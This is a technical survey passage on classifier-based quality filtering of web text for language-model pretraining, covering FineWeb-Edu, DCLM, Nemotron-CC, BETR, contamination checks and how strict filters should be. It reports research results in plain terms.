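FineWeb-Edu, released in 2024 by the FineWeb team, uses a language model's judgments in place of a set of positive examples. The team had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate 460,000 FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding up points for separate criteria. Early prompts risked favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts, so the final prompt asked about primary and middle school knowledge.

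Rating all of FineWeb with a 70-billion-parameter model would have been far too expensive, so the team fitted a linear regression that predicts Llama's rating from a page's embedding. They used 410,000 rated pages to fit it and 50,000 to check it. Scoring the full 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours. Keeping only pages with a rounded score of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens.

The FineWeb team tested the filtered data by training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens. Compared with unfiltered FineWeb, the MMLU score rose from 33% to 37% and the ARC score from 46% to 57%. The model reached 33.6% on MMLU after only 38 billion tokens, whereas a model trained on Matrix, the next-best open corpus on that test, needed 300 billion to reach a similar score. Both tests consist largely of school and university questions, so filtering for educational pages ought to raise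 scores on them. The filter also responds to how a page is presented. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that reformatting pages in the style of Wikipedia reversed the filter's decision for about 7% of them.

Because Llama produced the ratings, its licence limits how other developers can use them. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes repeating the procedure with the same prompt but an openly licensed model as the judge.

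Models trained on DCLM score higher on MMLU than models trained on FineWeb-Edu, but most of the gap seems to come from steps in the two pipelines other than the classifiers. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 276 billion tokens of each corpus and measured MMLU scores of 37.3% for FineWeb-Edu and 50.8% for DCLM, though the two were much closer when they scored full answers instead of letters. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, also found a gap, of 10.5 points, with 8-billion-parameter models. But when they applied the two classifiers to the same 13 snapshots of Common Crawl, the MMLU scores were 55.4% with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 56.0% with DCLM's.

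### Combining several classifiers

The two classifiers led to almost equally good models but mostly chose different pages. Su and colleagues looked at the pages in one snapshot that at least one of the classifiers rated as high quality. Both classifiers rated only 10% of these pages highly, while FineWeb-Edu's alone picked 35% and DCLM's alone picked 54%. A single classifier evidently misses a lot of useful text.

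Nemotron-CC, a corpus from the chip company Nvidia, combines three classifiers to recover some of it. One is DCLM's fastText model. The other two predict ratings of educational value, as FineWeb-Edu's does, but they learned from two different judges, Mistral's 8x22B model and Nvidia's own Nemotron-340B. The pipeline works as follows:

1. Each classifier ranks all the pages and divides them into 20 equal groups, numbered from 0 to 19.
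2. A page's final score is the highest of its three numbers. If one classifier puts it in the top 5%, it scores 19, whatever the others say.
3. To find out how useful each group is, Su and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that was 70% of the way through training and continued for 50 billion tokens, with about a third of the text coming from that group.
4. They merged the 20 groups into five quality tiers according to the results on nine tasks.

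The third step is the unusual one, because it checks the scores against what a model actually learns.

| Classifier | Share rated high quality | MMLU | Average of nine other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 55.4% | 59.0% |
| DCLM | 11% | 56.0% | 58.4% |
| Three combined | 25% | 56.4% | 59.4% |

The combination's small lead in average accuracy is not convincing because it depends on one test, SocialIQA. The model trained on text picked by DCLM's classifier scored 33.9% there, about what guessing would give. Without that test, DCLM's classifier would have the highest average of the three. The combination's real advantage is that it accepts more than twice as much text as either of the others, with no visible loss of accuracy.

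A model trained on a high-quality portion of Nemotron-CC scored 59.0% on MMLU, against 53.4% for one trained on DCLM. However, nearly half of that portion is question-and-answer text that a language model wrote from the best pages, so the gain isn't due to the classifiers alone.

Su and colleagues also found that classifiers can prevent some of the damage done by heuristic filters. The usual filters deleted 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. The MMLU score was 54.1% when the filters applied to every page and 57.5% when they applied only to lower-rated pages. The average on the other tasks hardly changed. Nemotron-CC is still in use. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a training corpus that includes about 4.28 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC's original web text.

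### A stronger corpus in 2026

*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each page nine scores instead of one. The corpus comes from the Chinese company Meituan and has 2 trillion tokens. GPT-4o rated 500,000 pages on qualities such as coherence, completeness, knowledge and reasoning, and a model with 300 million parameters learned to imitate those ratings. The pipeline drops pages that fail badly on writing, coherence, completeness or safety, then samples the rest with weights based 60% on the value of their content and 40% on how much they differ from other pages.

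They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora and averaged ten benchmarks:

| Corpus | Average | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuraWeb | 48.1% | 47.2% | 71.1% |
| DCLM | 46.3% | 39.2% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron-CC | 45.7% | 36.3% | 72.8% |
| Dolma 3 | 45.3% | 40.6% | 66.9% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 44.3% | 28.0% | 67.2% |

CuraWeb's lead over DCLM was still about two points after a trillion tokens. At 200 billion tokens, nearly nine-tenths of the lead came from three of the ten tests: MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. On the other seven, CuraWeb was ahead by an average of only 0.3 points. It is the strongest of these corpora for knowledge questions and roughly level with DCLM on common sense and reading.

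When Li, Zhou and colleagues replaced the weighted sampling with uniform sampling, performance fell, so the quality and diversity scores do help. Performance also fell without semantic deduplication, which had not helped DCLM. The two teams used different embedding models and deletion rules. CuraWeb's version deletes a page only when it is similar to several others, and it detected groups of hundreds of thousands of near-identical template pages, such as salary calculators for each US state.

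### Languages other than English

A fastText model trained on English words does not work on Arabic. Messmer, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection*, therefore trained a separate classifier for each language. Their positive examples were exam questions, conversations with assistants, and instructions with answers, all from datasets that cover many languages. Their negative examples were random pages from FineWeb2.

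They compared three ways to score a page in Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish:

- fastText, as in DCLM
- a small neural network that takes an embedding of the page's first 512 tokens
- the similarity between the page's embedding and the closest of 8,192 positive examples

The neural network did best and fastText came second. Filtering by similarity to the closest example was barely better than no filter, and slightly worse than no filter with the larger set of positives. The neural network's result seems to conflict with DCLM, where a classifier on embeddings did not help at all. But DCLM's classifier was linear and used a different embedding model, so using embeddings is probably not the problem.

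A 1-billion-parameter model trained on filtered text can match the baseline's MMLU score with as little as 15% of the training tokens. In Chinese, German and French, models trained on the top 10% of pages needed about 20 billion tokens to reach the level that models trained on unfiltered text reached after 119 billion. That is a large reduction, but the score to match was low. The French baseline scored 27.1% on a test where guessing gives 25%, and the filtered model finished at 29.0%. The classifier's positive examples also included translated MMLU questions, so MMLU is a test that favors it. Other French results were mixed. ARC rose from 28.5% to 31.8% and HellaSwag from 51.8% to 53.8%, but scores fell on two other question-answering tests.

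Gains were smaller in Arabic and Danish. These languages have so little web text that Messmer and colleagues had to keep 56% of the Arabic pages and 65% of the Danish ones to have enough training data. The choice of positive examples mattered here too. When they took positive examples only from an exam collection whose German part is mostly driving-test questions, the resulting filter did worse than no filter.

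Good positive examples are hard to find for most languages, so later projects have trained classifiers on scores from existing models. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used Qwen2.5-32B to rate 700,000 documents for a Portuguese corpus of about 320 billion tokens, then trained classifiers on the ratings. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated about 5 million pages from 100 languages into English and scored the translations with the English classifiers from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from embeddings of the original pages. Because the embedding model places texts with similar meanings close together whatever their language, the network can also score text in languages absent from its training data.

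Models with 1 billion parameters, trained on English and 20 other languages, averaged 38.5% over nine benchmarks without a classifier, 40.9% with the 2025 method, and 41.4% with the adapted FineWeb-Edu classifier. The last two scores are too close to show which method is better, but the 2025 method needs no examples in each language. Even a version that learned only from English pages led to clearly higher scores than unfiltered text. In an 8-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 9.5 trillion tokens, switching to filtered text for the last 63 billion raised the average by at most 0.6 points over unfiltered text. This is weak evidence of how much a large model would gain from filtered text throughout, because the filtered part was less than 1% of its training.

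## Does a quality score measure quality or resemblance to the tests?

A filter like DCLM's, trained on answers to questions, may select text that makes a model better in general, or only text that resembles the tests. Researchers have studied this by working out what a classifier's score means and by building a filter that deliberately selects text similar to test questions.

### What the score means

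Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, which they later published at the ICML conference as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, start from a classifier that learns from equal numbers of documents from a good set, such as a collection of answers, and from the pool. Write p_good(x) for the probability of document x in the good set and p_pool(x) for its probability in the pool. If x comes from an equal mix of the two, Bayes' rule gives the chance that it came from the good set:

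s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_pool(x))

A perfect classifier would output exactly this number. Dividing the top and bottom by p_pool(x), and writing r(x) for the ratio p_good(x) / p_pool(x), gives:

s(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + 1)

The score rises with the ratio r, so both rank pages in the same order. A page can score well because it is common in the good set or because it is rare in the pool.

Here are two kinds of document, with invented probabilities, for a good set made of answers to questions:

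| Document | Share of good set | Share of pool | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatty reply recommending a film | 0.08% | 0.04% | 2 | 0.67 |
| A worked chemistry problem | 0.02% | 0.002% | 10 | 0.91 |

The film reply is four times as typical of the good set, but the chemistry problem scores higher because it is rare on the web. A filter that keeps only pages with a ratio of at least 5 removes all the film replies. This in effect filters the good set too, by dropping the part that looks like ordinary web text. Nait Saada and colleagues think this helps, because the documents in a good set that most resemble a noisy web crawl are probably its worst.

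### Higher test scores without closer imitation

They tested this with models of 350 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens from the web corpus RedPajama-V2. The five good sets were OpenOrca (answers written by GPT models), KnowledgePile (scientific blogs and papers), OpenWebMath, DCLM's mix of instructions and Reddit explanations, and ARC-Easy, the easier of the two ARC tests. With four of the five, accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as the filter became stricter. With OpenWebMath, it rose at first but fell at the strictest settings, perhaps because the selected text was too specialized.

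If a filter worked by finding text similar to the good set, a stricter filter should lower the model's loss on the good set. That happened only when the good set was ARC-Easy itself. For the other good sets, the loss fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter. For a model that had learned its training text perfectly, this loss would equal a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the filtered text's distribution is from that of the good set. A rising loss therefore suggests that strict filtering moves the training text away from the good set, though a model with 350 million parameters gives only a rough measure of the distance.

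To explain the U-shape, they split KnowledgePile into tenths by the classifier's score. As the filter became stricter, the loss on the top tenth fell steadily, while the loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. The curve for the whole set averages these trends. The higher-scoring tenths were also closer to ARC-Easy in embedding space. Further training on the top tenth improved a larger model's ARC-Easy score, but training on the same number of tokens from the whole of KnowledgePile did not.

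Importance sampling selects data to match the composition of the good set, so if that set had four film replies for every chemistry problem, the selected data would have about the same ratio. With OpenOrca as the good set, importance sampling gave a lower loss on OpenOrca than the classifier did, but a worse score on ARC-Easy. It gave a better ARC-Easy score than the classifier only when ARC-Easy was the good set, which suggests that matching the good set closely is useful mainly when the good set is also the test.

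Nait Saada and colleagues also asked whether it would be better to train on the good set itself if it were large enough. They took the top 20% of the web corpus by similarity to OpenOrca and treated it as a new good set. A model trained directly on this set scored 50.1%. They then used the set to train a second classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% by the new score scored 53.8%. The new good set was filtered web text, so the result doesn't show that a filtered crawl beats a large, carefully edited collection.

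A classifier learns some features that have nothing to do with quality. OpenOrca's texts are shorter than typical web pages, so the classifier gave short pages higher scores. This bias disappeared only when the negative examples were equally short.

The last experiment compares classifier scores with a kind of quality that few would dispute. Nait Saada and colleagues shuffled the tokens in some documents to make a series of corpora with more and more shuffled documents. They call corpus A better than corpus B if a model trained on A predicts B's text better than a model trained on B does. This can happen because training is imperfect, and a model may learn faster from clean text. Corpora with fewer shuffled documents were mostly better by this definition, except among the cleanest ones.

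Text sorted by classifier score did not meet this definition. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the bottom 30% and the top 5% of pages better than models trained on those same groups, possibly because the middle of the range is more diverse. By this definition, a page in the top 5% is not better than an average one. The definition is demanding, though, and a filter that fails it can still be useful, because removing the worst pages helps even if the score doesn't separate good pages from excellent ones.

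### Selecting pages that resemble the tests

If filters succeed partly by finding text close to the benchmarks, aiming at the benchmarks directly should work even better. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, built such a filter and called it benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR. It works in three steps:

1. Compute embeddings for the benchmark questions, together with their answers, and for a sample of 10 million web pages.
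2. Let each question rank all the sampled pages by similarity, and give each page the best rank it gets from any question.
3. Train a fastText classifier to recognize the top 10% of the sample, then use it to score the whole pool.

A page that ranks third for one question and last for every other therefore scores higher than a page that ranks 500th for all of them. With 7-billion-parameter models, using the best rank gave an average score of 62.2% on ten standard tests, while a formula that favoured pages moderately close to many questions gave 58.2%. A simpler fastText classifier, trained to tell benchmark questions from web pages, gave 59.7%. Its accuracy was 99.5%, so the task may have been too easy for it to learn anything useful about web pages.

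The questions came from the benchmarks' training sets, which are separate from the questions used for scoring. LAMBADA has only a test set, so it was split. Pages rarely looked much like the questions. Even the highest-ranked pages had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 means identical.

To measure the benefit, Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters. They fitted curves that predict test accuracy from compute, then calculated compute multipliers. A multiplier of 2 means the baseline corpus needs twice as much compute to reach the same score. When BETR targeted the ten standard tests, its multiplier was 2.1 over DCLM's filter and 4.7 over unfiltered text. The 2.1 figure combines a multiplier of 1.8 on DCLM's pool of rule-filtered text with one of 2.5 on the Nemotron-CC pool.

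These averages hide large differences between tests. The multipliers below compare each filter with no filter on DCLM's pool. PIQA tests physical common sense, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell which person or thing a pronoun refers to.

| Test | DCLM's filter | BETR aimed at 39 other tests | BETR aimed at the ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 10.2 | 13.5 | 17.9 |
| MMLU | 5.7 | 7.9 | 5.7 |
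| WinoGrande | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| PIQA | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.7 |
| Average score on all ten | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.7 |

DCLM's filter saves a lot of compute on school and university questions but none on PIQA. To reach the same PIQA score as with unfiltered text, the model needed twice as much compute when BETR targeted other tests, but only about a tenth as much when PIQA was one of the targets. The pages themselves hadn't changed, so a single scale from bad to good text can't explain both results.

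Filters that targeted a single test produced even more lopsided models. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% on the trivia test TriviaQA when the filter targeted TriviaQA, 33.7% without a filter, and 15.6% when the filter targeted HellaSwag.

Mizrahi and colleagues then checked what targeting the ten standard tests does to other abilities. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 200 per parameter, and also tested them on 39 benchmarks that don't overlap with the ten. These are the average scores on DCLM's pool:

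| Filter | Ten standard tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 44.2% |
| DCLM | 64.8% | 46.3% |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |

Aiming the filter at the ten tests raised their average by 3.2 points without improving results on the other 39. The ten cover trivia, science, common sense and language understanding, so a developer who looked only at them would have thought the model was better overall. On Nemotron-CC, the same filter did raise the average on the other 39 tests, from 45.0% to 48.5%, but DCLM's filter raised it to 50.4%.

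Good filters also select different pages. DCLM's filter and the version of BETR aimed at the 39 tests produced almost equally strong models, but their top 10% selections shared only 32% of pages. The selections from the two versions of BETR shared 47%, and their models had different strengths. In all these comparisons, the filters kept 10% of the tokens, but Mizrahi and colleagues found that the best fraction to keep depends on the amount of compute.

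### Leaked test questions

When a filter raises a model's MMLU score, there could be three causes. The filtered corpus may contain more of the actual MMLU questions (contamination). It may contain more exam-style text, which gives the model practice at that type of task. Or the model may have learned more and would also do better on tests that look nothing like MMLU.

Contamination is the easiest to check. Li and colleagues searched DCLM's filtered corpus for pages that contained a test question along with at least one of its answer options. For MMLU, they looked only for the last sentence of each question, to catch copies with different formatting. They removed the matching text and trained a new model with 7 billion parameters. It scored 52.7% on MMLU, up from 51.8%, and 78.4% on HellaSwag, up from 77.9%. If leaked questions had caused much of DCLM's gain, the scores should have fallen.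 The small increases are probably chance, since the MMLU scores of ten otherwise identical models in the BETR experiments had a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

Mizrahi and colleagues reached the same conclusion about BETR. When they removed passages that shared a run of 8 to 13 words with a test question, the average score fell from 62.5% to 62.3%. The score was also nearly the same whether BETR targeted the test questions (62.4%) or the separate training questions (62.3%).

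These checks can miss a reworded test question. *Soft Contamination* describes a search for such questions in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model. Embeddings were used to find candidates, and a language model judged them. The search covered 1% of the pre-training text and all the data from later stages of training. It found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the corpus contained a different function that does the same thing. Many of these matches are probably independent solutions to common problems rather than copies of the test.

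Training on reworded questions can raise scores a lot. The same paper reports fine-tuning Olmo 3, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. This dataset contained reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test that includes murder mysteries, along with worked reasoning from a stronger model. The score rose from 66% to about 86% on both that half and the other half, which the model had not seen in any form. On TrueDetective, a different mystery test, the score hardly changed. The pattern was less clear for other tests. Reworded logic puzzles did not help, while reworded MBPP exercises also improved results on a separate programming test, from 55% to 67%. These experiments used small amounts of concentrated data late in training, so they don't show how much a few reworded questions among trillions of pre-training tokens would matter.

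Some developers now look for reworded questions too. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks for AI agents against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Checking every page of a web crawl this thoroughly would take far more computation.

### Practice on the type of task

The model had become better at MuSR-style problems. Its gain on the unseen half of MuSR cannot come from leaked questions, because it never trained on any version of them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) argues that this kind of practice explains much of the apparent progress in language models. "Training on the test task" means any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as adding instructions with answers to the corpus. The term also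 covers choosing a corpus by how well models trained on it score on benchmarks, which is how Li and colleagues chose DCLM's classifier. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues think this makes comparisons misleading, though they don't consider it cheating.

"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 models that had only been pre-trained, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The study then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the gap was only half a point on each test. The older models had improved much more, presumably because the newer ones had already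 trained on similar material.

Changing the format of a test had a similar effect. On the harder ARC questions and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead when the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to the full answers. When the same questions had lettered options, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Memorization of the test questions is an unlikely explanation, because it would probably help in both formats. On MMLU, switching from letters to full answers cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8, so most of that lead came from being better at answering lettered questions, not necessarily from knowing more.

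This evidence doesn't show that quality filters work only by giving models practice for the tests. The 56 models differed in many ways besides their data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues released the first version of their paper in July 2024, before corpora like DCLM and FineWeb-Edu were in wide use, so few of the models can have trained on them.

The BETR experiments allow a more direct check because they include the same pool with and without DCLM's filter. Mizrahi and colleagues measured lettered MMLU scores of 27.4% for unfiltered text and 52.8% for filtered text after 140 billion tokens, and 54.6% and 63.1% after 1.4 trillion. The lead shrank from 25 points to 8.5, probably because the model trained on unfiltered text had barely learned to use the letters at first and later caught up. Practice with the format therefore seems to explain much of DCLM's advantage in short runs. It can't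 explain all of it, since the 5.7 multiplier for DCLM's filter on MMLU comes from scoring full answers, with no letters in the prompt.

### Gains on tests that nobody aimed at

Researchers could compare two corpora more fairly by training the resulting models on the same task-relevant data before testing them, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend. Mizrahi and colleagues did not check whether their gains last through later training. The next best evidence is how a filter performs on tests that were not used to design it.

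DCLM's gain of 2.1 points on the 39 other tests is imperfect evidence of this kind, because those tests come from DCLM's own test suite, which Li and colleagues used to compare their filters. The version of BETR aimed at those 39 tests gives cleaner evidence, because Mizrahi and colleagues didn't use the ten standard tests to design or adjust it. It raised the average on the ten by 1.7 points over unfiltered text on both pools. Aiming at the ten tests directly raised it by 3.2 points on DCLM's pool and 2.6 on Nemotron-CC, so more than half of the improvement was available without aiming at them. The variety of targets seems to matter, since results on the ten tests hardly changed as the number of targeted benchmarks went from one to five, but then rose steadily as more were added.

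However, the 1.7-point gain was uneven. On DCLM's pool, MMLU rose by 8.5 points and the two ARC tests by about 4 each. The other seven tests rose by an average of only 0.1, and two of them, HellaSwag and PIQA, fell. On Nemotron-CC, those seven rose by an average of 0.7. Filtering can therefore improve results on tests it did not target, but most of the improvement is on questions about school and university subjects.

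## How strict should the filter be?

Raising a quality filter's cutoff leaves better pages, at least by the filter's own score, but fewer of them. DCLM's full pipeline reduces a pool of 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or about 1.6%. Compute-optimal training of a model with a trillion parameters would take about 20 trillion tokens, which is more than five passes through DCLM's corpus.

Li and colleagues compared three cutoffs for DCLM's classifier by training 7-billion-parameter models on the pages that passed each one. The last column is centred accuracy over all 53 DCLM tasks.

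| Share of pages kept | CORE | MMLU | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41.0 | 29.2% | 21.4 |
| 15% | 39.8 | 27.2% | 21.5 |
| 20% | 38.7 | 24.2% | 20.3 |

The strictest filter, 10%, did best on CORE, and the score fell by a little over one point each time the cutoff was loosened. The evidence for choosing 10% over 15% is weaker, because the two tie over all 53 tasks and the MMLU scores are all close to the 25% expected from guessing. These runs also don't show whether 5% would have been better. The pool at this scale has 7.85 trillion tokens, and 1.6% of that is about 124 billion, slightly less than the 138 billion used for training. A much stricter filter would have meant training on some pages more than once.

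### Too strict even with enough text

A filter can also be too strict when there is no shortage of text. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter, which uses a classifier trained to tell Reddit-linked pages from ordinary crawl pages. This filter has no sharp cutoff. It keeps a page with score s, between 0 and 1, with probability

P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−α)

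A higher α makes the filter stricter. At α = 1, it keeps a page with a score of 0 half the time and a page with a score of 0.9 91% of the time. At α = 8, those chances fall to 0.4% and 47%. Gao used six settings, which discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. GPT-3's own filter discarded about 98.7%.

For each filter setting, Gao filtered enough of the crawl to collect 40 gigabytes of text, then trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it. As the filter became stricter, average zero-shot accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. Every model had the same amount of text, so a shortage of data can't explain the fall.

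Gao's explanation is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimize for it. The classifier's score is only a stand-in for quality, and many of the very highest-scoring pages score well because they look like Reddit-linked pages, whether or not they are good. To test this, Gao trained another classifier to recognize text that resembles books. If the filter were selecting good writing in general, the share of book-like documents should have risen with strictness, because bad pages look nothing like books. The share stayed about level until the filter was discarding some 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts declined even earlier. Scores on LAMBADA, whose text resembles those books, began to fall at a somewhat stricter setting than the share of book-like documents did.

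The point at which stricter filtering starts to hurt depends on the classifier. In DCLM, a classifier trained with Reddit-linked pages as positive examples already gave worse results than no classifier when only the top 10% of pages were kept. But with most of the classifiers that Nait Saada and colleagues tested, ARC-Easy scores kept rising as the filter became stricter. A developer therefore can't assume that a cutoff that works for one classifier will work for another.

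### Larger models and looser filters

Mizrahi and colleagues asked whether the best cutoff also depends on compute. They used BETR, their filter that favors pages close to benchmark questions, and aimed it at the ten standard tests. On the Nemotron-CC pool they compared keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of tokens, always with new text and a compute-optimal model size. Keeping 3% was best for small budgets, 10% at around 10²² operations, and 30% beyond 10²³. They summarized the trend as

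F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where F is the best percentage to keep and C is the training compute in operations.

They describe this as a rise from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to 30% at 10²³, but the formula gives a smaller change. A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies F by 1,000^0.25, which is 5.6, so F rises from 4% to about 22%. The figures differ because they tested only four shares, each about three times the last, and the best share could only move between those values. The figure for 10²³ is also a prediction, because the runs used to fit the curves stop at 6 × 10²¹ operations, about a seventeenth of that.

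On DCLM's pool of rule-filtered text, the best share grew more slowly, as C^0.14, which gives 4% at 10²⁰ operations and 10% at 10²³. The recommended shares for two web pools filtered by similar rules thus differ by a factor of two at the larger budget.

The trend is even weaker when only the training run gets longer. For a model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters, the best share grew as D^0.13, where D is the number of training tokens, so ten times as many tokens raised it by about a third. Mizrahi and colleagues predict that keeping 10% would remain better than keeping 30% up to at least 10²⁴ operations, or about 25 trillion tokens for a model of that size.

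In compute-optimal training, model size and token count (D) each grow roughly as C^0.5, where C is compute. If the best share of data to keep grows as D^0.13, the extra tokens account for only about C^0.065 of the C^0.25 trend. By this rough estimate, most of the loosening would come from the larger models. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that a larger model can get useful information out of noisier text.

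Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same trend with ordinary quality classifiers, varying the good set, the model size and the length of training. The best share differed from one setting to another, but they saw no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They think relying on extrapolation probably led Mizrahi and colleagues to a different answer.

That criticism is fair for the 30% figure, but the move from 3% to 10% happened mostly within the range that Mizrahi and colleagues measured. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. The runs that Nait Saada and colleagues list range from about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations to about 9 × 10²⁰, the largest being 1.3 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. Over that range, the DCLM version of the formula predicts an increase only from about 2.6% to 5.2%, which noise on a few benchmarks could easily hide. The direction of the trend is plausible,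 but its exponent is too uncertain for choosing a cutoff.

### When the good data starts to repeat

Mizrahi and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of text. When the supply is limited, developers have a separate reason to loosen the filter. Goyal, Maini and colleagues measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) using CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and usually train for many epochs.

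Goyal and colleagues started with 128 million image-caption pairs and applied the filter used to build LAION, a widely used image dataset, which kept about 10% of them. After training on 128 million samples, counting repeats, a model trained on the filtered data scored an average of 7.5 points higher across 18 tasks than one trained on the unfiltered pool. The lead then shrank, and after about 450 million samples the model trained on unfiltered data was ahead. By then, the model trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, while the other had seen each pair three or four times.

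They modelled this with a scaling law in which the error after n samples is

y = a × n^b + d

Here d is the error that no amount of data removes, and b is negative, with a larger magnitude for better data. When they split the pool by quality score, b was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth-best. On repeated data, b shrinks with each pass:

b after k earlier passes = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

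The constant τ is the number of passes after which the data's value halves. After four passes, the best tenth of the data was worth less than the fourth-best tenth. So the best filter for accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image test, kept the top 10% of pairs for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for runs of 100 to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs.

The exact numbers don't apply to language models. CLIP learns by comparing every image in a batch with every caption, so doubling a dataset quadruples the number of possible comparisons, and Goyal and colleagues note that a larger pool might push the crossing point much later. Language models also rarely repeat their data 35 times. But in principle the same thing should happen to them, and a group at Stanford University studied the extreme case in 2026.

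### Training on the whole crawl

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked which dataset gives the lowest loss if compute is no object. For a dataset S, they define its value as

L*(S) = the lowest loss over all model sizes and training lengths

This is a different question from DCLM's, which fixes both. Nobody can train on all of Common Crawl many times over, so they took random samples of DCLM's 240-trillion-token pool, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters on them, often for many epochs. They used five filters from DCLM's code, each applied to the same 670-million-token sample:

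| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| At least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little repetition within the page | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All of RefinedWeb's rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM's full pipeline | 2.1% | 14 million |

The measure was average loss on three collections of clean text: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, a set of machine-written educational texts. These should favor filtered data, since all three are much closer to DCLM's corpus than to a raw crawl.

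At small compute budgets, the unfiltered sample was the worst choice. For models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss of all, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text, and loss was still falling as model size increased. With the 15-million-parameter model, unfiltered text showed no sign of overtaking four of the filters, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes through the sample. The exception was DCLM's pipeline, which had left that model only 14 million tokens.

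The comparison with DCLM may reflect a shortage of text more than its quality, since 14 million tokens may be too few for any model. Mohri and colleagues therefore ran DCLM's filter on a larger sample to produce 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb's rules had left. Large models trained for long enough still did better on the original unfiltered sample and on the loosely filtered ones. This makes a shortage of text a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the unfiltered sample was still almost seven times larger. However, a filter that keeps 2% of the text will discard the rest whatever the size of the crawl, and Mohri and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of that loss.

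Results on PIQA, ARC-Easy and SocialIQA followed roughly the same pattern, with much more noise. The loss figures are the better evidence here.

Nearly three-quarters of the sample fails the English filter, yet putting the rejected text back lowered the loss on English text. Some of the rejected text is presumably English that the classifier missed, and some is in other languages. The experiments don't separate the two, so they can't show how much of the benefit comes from low-quality English pages, which are what people usually mean when they talk about filtering.

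### Adding junk on purpose

If unfiltered text does no lasting harm, a large model should also tolerate text that is plainly useless. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample. One was strings of words drawn at random from a list of 10,000 nonsense words, which they had made from random letters. The other was more Common Crawl pages, with the words on each page shuffled. At most, they added eight times as much shuffled text as there was original text, which left only about a tenth of the documents intact.

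Nonsense words and shuffled pages both hurt the 15-million-parameter model at every dose. In larger models, the nonsense words did almost no harm, and a small dose of 20% helped slightly, perhaps because it made the model less likely to memorize the sample. The shuffled pages did better than the nonsense words. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model had a lower loss with shuffled pages than without them at every dose except the largest, where it was still improving when training stopped.

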